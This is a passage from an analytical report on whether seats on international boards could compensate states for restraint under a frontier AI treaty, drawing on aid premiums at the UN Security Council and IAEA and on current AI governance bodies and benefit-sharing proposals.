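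One check in Kuziemko and Werker's appendix adds the rich states back, which raises the sample from 4,902 to 5,975 observations. The busy-year increase in US aid rises from 170 to 212 percent, while the increase in middling years falls from 61 to 22 percent. The larger busy-year increase probably reflects aid in the 1940s more than a premium for rich states. The check sorts countries by their income in 2003, and most of the years from 1946 to 1952 count as busy. Belgium, Norway and the Netherlands each sat on the Council in that period, when the United States was paying to rebuild western Europe. Dropping only the years in which a country's income was above $10,000 per person instead gives a busy-year increase of 95 percent. None of these estimates isolates the effect for countries that were rich while they served.

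A rich government might exchange its vote for something other than aid, such as a trade deal, protection or advanced chips. No study of the Council has estimated what such exchanges are worth. G is therefore unknown for Japan and Germany, and $35 million would matter little to either of them. India is in the sample, but the early draft of the study found no extra economic aid for populous members, even in years of major crises.

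States with no frontier programme, by contrast, give up little now, so a seat could cover much of the cost. They lose the chance to build such a programme later. Suppose a treaty lasts twenty years, and a government has a 5 percent chance of being able to develop an AI industry worth $2 billion a year ten years from now. Its expected loss is $100 million a year in the second decade, which has a present value of about $311 million. One term on a board with a Council-sized premium is worth about $90 million, or 29 percent of that loss. A permanent seat with the same premium would more than cover it.

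So a seat works best as a substitute for money in deals that need little money to begin with. Offering seats could still be useful, since most signatories of a broad treaty would be states that need little money to sign, but it would do little to persuade the few governments whose restraint matters most.

### Who pays for the seat's value

Whether a seat saves the paying states $35 million a year, as the example in the table suggests, depends on where the premium comes from. Suppose the United States and its partners owe a state $1 billion a year and instead offer it a seat and $965 million. If they then send it $35 million in extra aid to secure its vote, they have spent the full $1 billion and also given up some control over the body.

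If a rival government pays the $35 million, the United States and its partners save money, but the rival gets the vote and gains influence over the rules the treaty was meant to enforce.

Vote-buying is most dangerous when a board has to decide whether a state has cheated. Suppose an AI agency has a board of 35 states, a finding of cheating needs 18 votes, and 20 members intend to vote for it. The accused state then has to buy off three of them, which costs $105 million at the premium for an ordinary year and $333 million at the premium for a year of major crises. If the forbidden programme is worth $1 billion a year, the accused state could pay the higher sum with four months' gains.

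The accusers can also bid for votes, but it would be expensive. In a 1996 model of vote buying that Kuziemko and Werker cite, Groseclose and Snyder show that a buyer may want many more votes than it needs because a bare majority is the cheapest for an opponent to break. If the accusers had 25 votes, the accused state would have to turn eight of them. Paying 25 members the ordinary premium would cost the accusers $875 million a year.

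Vote buying has probably strengthened enforcement in some past cases. In the Council studies, the main buyer was the United States, which often wanted support for sanctions or force against a weaker state. A state that secretly built frontier AI might be much richer than Iraq was in 1990, and its government would have more to lose. Vote buying could therefore make a treaty stricter with poor states and more lenient with rich ones.

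The voting rule can change the price. If penalties applied automatically unless 24 of the 35 members voted to lift them, the accused state in the first example would start with 15 members on its side and need nine more, which would cost $315 million in an ordinary year. A secret ballot would also make it harder for a buyer to check whether it got the votes it paid for. The public couldn't check either, and buyers have valued Council votes partly because they are public.

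### Seats on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency

The closest precedent for paid restraint is nuclear non-proliferation. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), most states have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects these states and also helps its members use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and energy. Developing countries see this help, called technical cooperation, as development aid, while rich countries tend to see it as a concession that lets them focus the agency on inspections.

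The agency's Board of Governors has 35 members. About a third have seats because the agency considers them among the most advanced in nuclear technology, either in the world or in their region. The General Conference of all members elects the rest for two years. The Board approves the aid and judges whether states have kept their promises. In the 2000s it referred Iran's nuclear programme to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. A Board member therefore has a vote it could sell and a say over aid money.

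Getmansky's *Who Gets What from IOs?* provides measured evidence on these seats, with 1,313 observations of 157 member states from 2004 to 2012. The agency published which countries received aid but not which had applied, so a country without aid may have been refused or may never have applied. Most rich members don't apply.

Getmansky found no general premium for Board members, who were, if anything, less likely than other states to receive aid, probably because many were too advanced to need it. But a Board seat raised the chance of aid by about 10 percentage points among states whose votes in the UN General Assembly were far from those of the United States (0.75 or more on a scale from 0 to 1). The agency and its largest donors probably had no need to pay friendly governments, but valued the cooperation of unfriendly ones.

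Several features of the study weaken that result:

- The estimate that the seat's effect grows with distance from the United States is significant only at the 10 percent level.
- The equations have no country effects, so they largely compare different states with each other. At the World Bank's private lending arm, about four fifths of the apparent premium vanished once Dreher and colleagues compared each country with itself.
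- Getmansky reran the test without the half of the sample closest to the United States and considered the result similar. In the main version, however, the seat starts to help at a distance of about 0.45, and in the smaller sample only at about 0.80. For a state at 0.7, the two versions disagree about whether a seat helps or hurts.

The abstract of the published version, Getmansky (2017), in *Who gets what from international organizations?*, makes a broader claim. It reports that Board membership raises the likelihood of aid, and that only the effect on the amount of aid is limited to states that differ from the United States. The tables in the accepted manuscript support the narrower claim better.

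Among states that received aid, elected Board members did not get measurably more. Members with designated seats did, if they were far from the United States. A country like South Africa got about 77 percent more than a similar country without a designated seat, with a confidence interval from 21 to 159 percent. Because these states sit on the Board almost continuously, the effect of the seat is hard to separate from the effect of having the region's leading nuclear industry.

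The average recipient got about $400,000 a year in 2009 dollars, so an increase of 77 percent is worth about $470,000 in current dollars. If restraint costs $1 billion a year, that is about 0.05 percent of the cost. From 2004 to 2012, the agency's whole fund for national projects, shared among more than a hundred countries, paid out only about twice as much a year as one temporary Council member gains in an ordinary year.

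States have nevertheless fought over these seats for seventy years. A new study by Noah Mayhew traces the arguments over the Board's composition back to 1955, two years before the agency existed, according to VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna. Twelve members still can't qualify for a seat because they belong to none of the agency's regional groups. Governments are unlikely to argue this long over half a million dollars, so the dispute is some of the best evidence that N is much larger than the premium. Prestige could account for part of N, and so could the fear of being judged by a Board with no friends on it.

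Getmansky also estimated what the agency paid for something closer to restraint. The Additional Protocol is an optional agreement that lets inspectors look for activities a state has not declared. States politically distant from the United States were about 10 percentage points more likely to receive aid after the protocol took effect. For a country like Cuba, which accepted it in 2004, the amount rose by 27 percent, or about $110,000 a year in 2009 dollars. The United Arab Emirates received less than $100,000 a year before it signed in 2009. It received $455,700 that year and up to $706,727 later, but it was also starting a nuclear power programme, so it had more reason to ask for help.

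Those payments are far too small to explain why governments accepted intrusive inspections. By June 2016 the protocol was in force or provisionally in force for most of the agency's members, so their main reasons must have been security, pressure from large states or bilateral deals. Getmansky cites Daniel Verdier's (2008) argument that governments with no interest in nuclear weapons join for the treaty's ordinary benefits, while those that would find compliance burdensome get extra offers from individual states. An AI treaty could similarly offer a standard package to most members, with private bargains for the few that could build frontier AI.

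The nuclear record also shows that benefits can be tied only loosely to restraint. Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the United States then listed as sponsors of terrorism, together received more than $55 million in technical aid from 1997 to 2007, according to a US government review in Iran Watch's *Report on Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009). India, Israel and Pakistan also received aid, although they had never joined the NPT. Syria sat on the Board in 2005 and 2006, and its aid rose from around $500,000 a year to $1.3 million just afterwards. It is listed as a suspected weapons state from 2007 in Getmansky's data. The agency can refuse aid, as it did in 2006 when Iran asked for help with a research reactor, but many developing countries oppose any formal link between aid and inspections.

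Copying the IAEA's Board would create a further problem for AI. The Board reserves places for the states with the most advanced nuclear technology, and a state can have a large civilian nuclear industry without building a bomb. Frontier AI has no such clear division between permitted and forbidden kinds. If an AI agency reserved places for the most advanced AI states, a government that agreed to restraint could lose its claim to the kind of place that has brought IAEA members more money.

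### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The existing AI bodies offer states much less than the IAEA does. Whether a seat could have a price depends on what the holder would decide and whether money comes with it.

| Body or proposal | What a holder would decide | Money attached |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | The content of reports, but no state holds a seat | None for states |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Co-chairs steer the talks and every state can take part | None |
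| Manchester Compact | Britain has proposed principles but no seats or votes | No shared fund proposed |
| A fund to share AI's benefits | Possibly who gets chips, access or profits | Yes, but nobody has set one up |

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue in 2025. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts for three years from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve "in their personal capacity", according to UN Secretary-General Guterres in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), they choose two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

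A government can't sell the vote of an expert who doesn't represent it, so the panel's design brings the seat premium to about zero. A bloc of 134 developing countries asked for a loose link through which governments could guide the panel and for more say in choosing its members, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc. Rich countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence.

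Such a link would have given governments something to withhold, as they have in the UN's climate panel, where they help to set the questions and approve the wording of report summaries line by line. This slows the climate panel's assessments, which take six to seven years each, and disputes between governments have made approval harder. The AI panel produces a report every year. Its independence protects the science, but also means that a place on it can't compensate a state for anything.

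The US government would also be an unlikely buyer of influence over the panel. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer quotes a US representative, Lovelace, as saying, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence. A government that rejects a body's authority has less reason to pay for votes in it, though it may pay other states to reject that authority too.

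The Global Dialogue is a meeting for all states, so ordinary membership gives no state an advantage. Only the two co-chair positions are scarce. For the second session, in New York in May 2027, the president of the General Assembly chose Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has around 50,000 people, and South Korea. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the co-chairs have to lead talks on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which will feed into a UN review in September 2027. States still disagree about what institutions AI governance needs.

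Co-chairs influence the themes, the timetable and the first drafts, much as the Security Council's president influences its agenda. Large states may well court Saint Kitts and Nevis for a few months. But the result will be a political text with no fund attached, so the premium would more likely resemble what a Council member gets in a quiet year than in a busy one.

The Security Council could itself vote on AI restraint. If an AI agency referred violations to it, as the IAEA did with Iran, the ten temporary members would have votes to sell under rules that researchers have already studied. The published premiums would apply most directly in that case, and they would go to whichever states were serving, whether or not those states had given up anything.

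### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents; independent experts check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain has proposed no board, votes or shared fund to go with them.

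The third guardrail is the one that could create seats. Someone would have to choose the independent experts and decide what happens after a bad report, and any state with a leading AI company would value a place on the committee that did so. Britain is currently offering other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Britain controls this benefit in kind, and a government can ask for it without holding a seat anywhere.

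Two obstacles make a body with real votes unlikely soon. G20 members agreed in September 2026 on a US-led approach that favours existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). The objectives the G20 (2026) published are voluntary, and their supporters under an "AI Prosperity Compact" are companies, universities and research bodies. The second obstacle is that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China, according to Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026).

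Few states have a voice of their own in the G20. The rest are represented only through the European Union or the African Union, or not at all. If the compact grew to limit every state, those outside the G20 would be accepting restraint that others had designed, and their compensation would have to be money, technology or a place in some new body.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closer to a design in which seats would matter. It examines how control over computing power could support each of four arrangements, and one of its opening questions is how to give governments a reason to take part. An IAEA for AI would presumably need a governing board, but the nuclear evidence suggests that a seat on it would bring in little money unless members gave the agency a much larger fund. The fourth arrangement, a partnership between the United States and its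 allies, would mostly seat rich states, and the aid studies don't estimate what a seat is worth to them.

### Sharing the benefits of AI

Proposals for sharing AI's benefits are the most likely source of a large fund. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines benefit sharing as efforts to speed up other countries' access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. The aims include inclusive growth and technological self-determination for poorer countries. A government could also reserve benefits for states that join an agreement and keep to it.

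In a summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe three approaches: sharing resources, sharing access and sharing profits. A seat would have a different value under each.

If the fund shared resources such as chips, someone would have to decide which states got them first. This resembles the IBRD, where a seat seems to be worth most when many governments want loans at once. Board members' gains would come partly from the other states. Suppose a fund worth $10 billion a year serves 100 states, of which 25 sit on its board. An equal division gives each state $100 million. If the board decides case by case and each member ends up with twice as much as each non-member, members get $160 million and non-members $80 million. A study comparing the two groups would report a premium of $80 million, although a member is only $60 million better off than under equal division. Each non-member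 is $20 million worse off, and may have accepted just as much restraint as the members.

A treaty could promise everyone a fair division by fixing the shares in advance, as IDA largely does, but negotiators could then no longer deduct the value of a seat from the compensation.

Access to advanced models, the second approach, would make a seat a kind of insurance. If access were worth $500 million a year to a country's economy, and the risk of losing it in a given year were 5 percent without a seat and 1 percent with one, the seat would be worth about $20 million a year, even if the board never voted. This value would not appear in any record of aid or loans.

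Profit sharing is the easiest arrangement to write as a formula. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) cite it as a deliberate way to distribute gains that markets might leave concentrated, and they stress how much the rivalry between the United States and China shapes who benefits from AI.

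That rivalry points to a problem with every form of compensation. A state that stops developing frontier AI gives something up at once but would receive much of its payment later, from governments or companies that may have changed their minds. The recent cuts in US aid show how quickly such money can disappear. Suppose a state is promised $100 million a year and thinks it has a 50 percent chance of being paid without a seat on the board that releases the money, and an 80 percent chance with one. The seat adds $30 million a year to the expected payment, about as much as the ordinary premium for sitting on the Security Council, even if nobody buys the state's vote.
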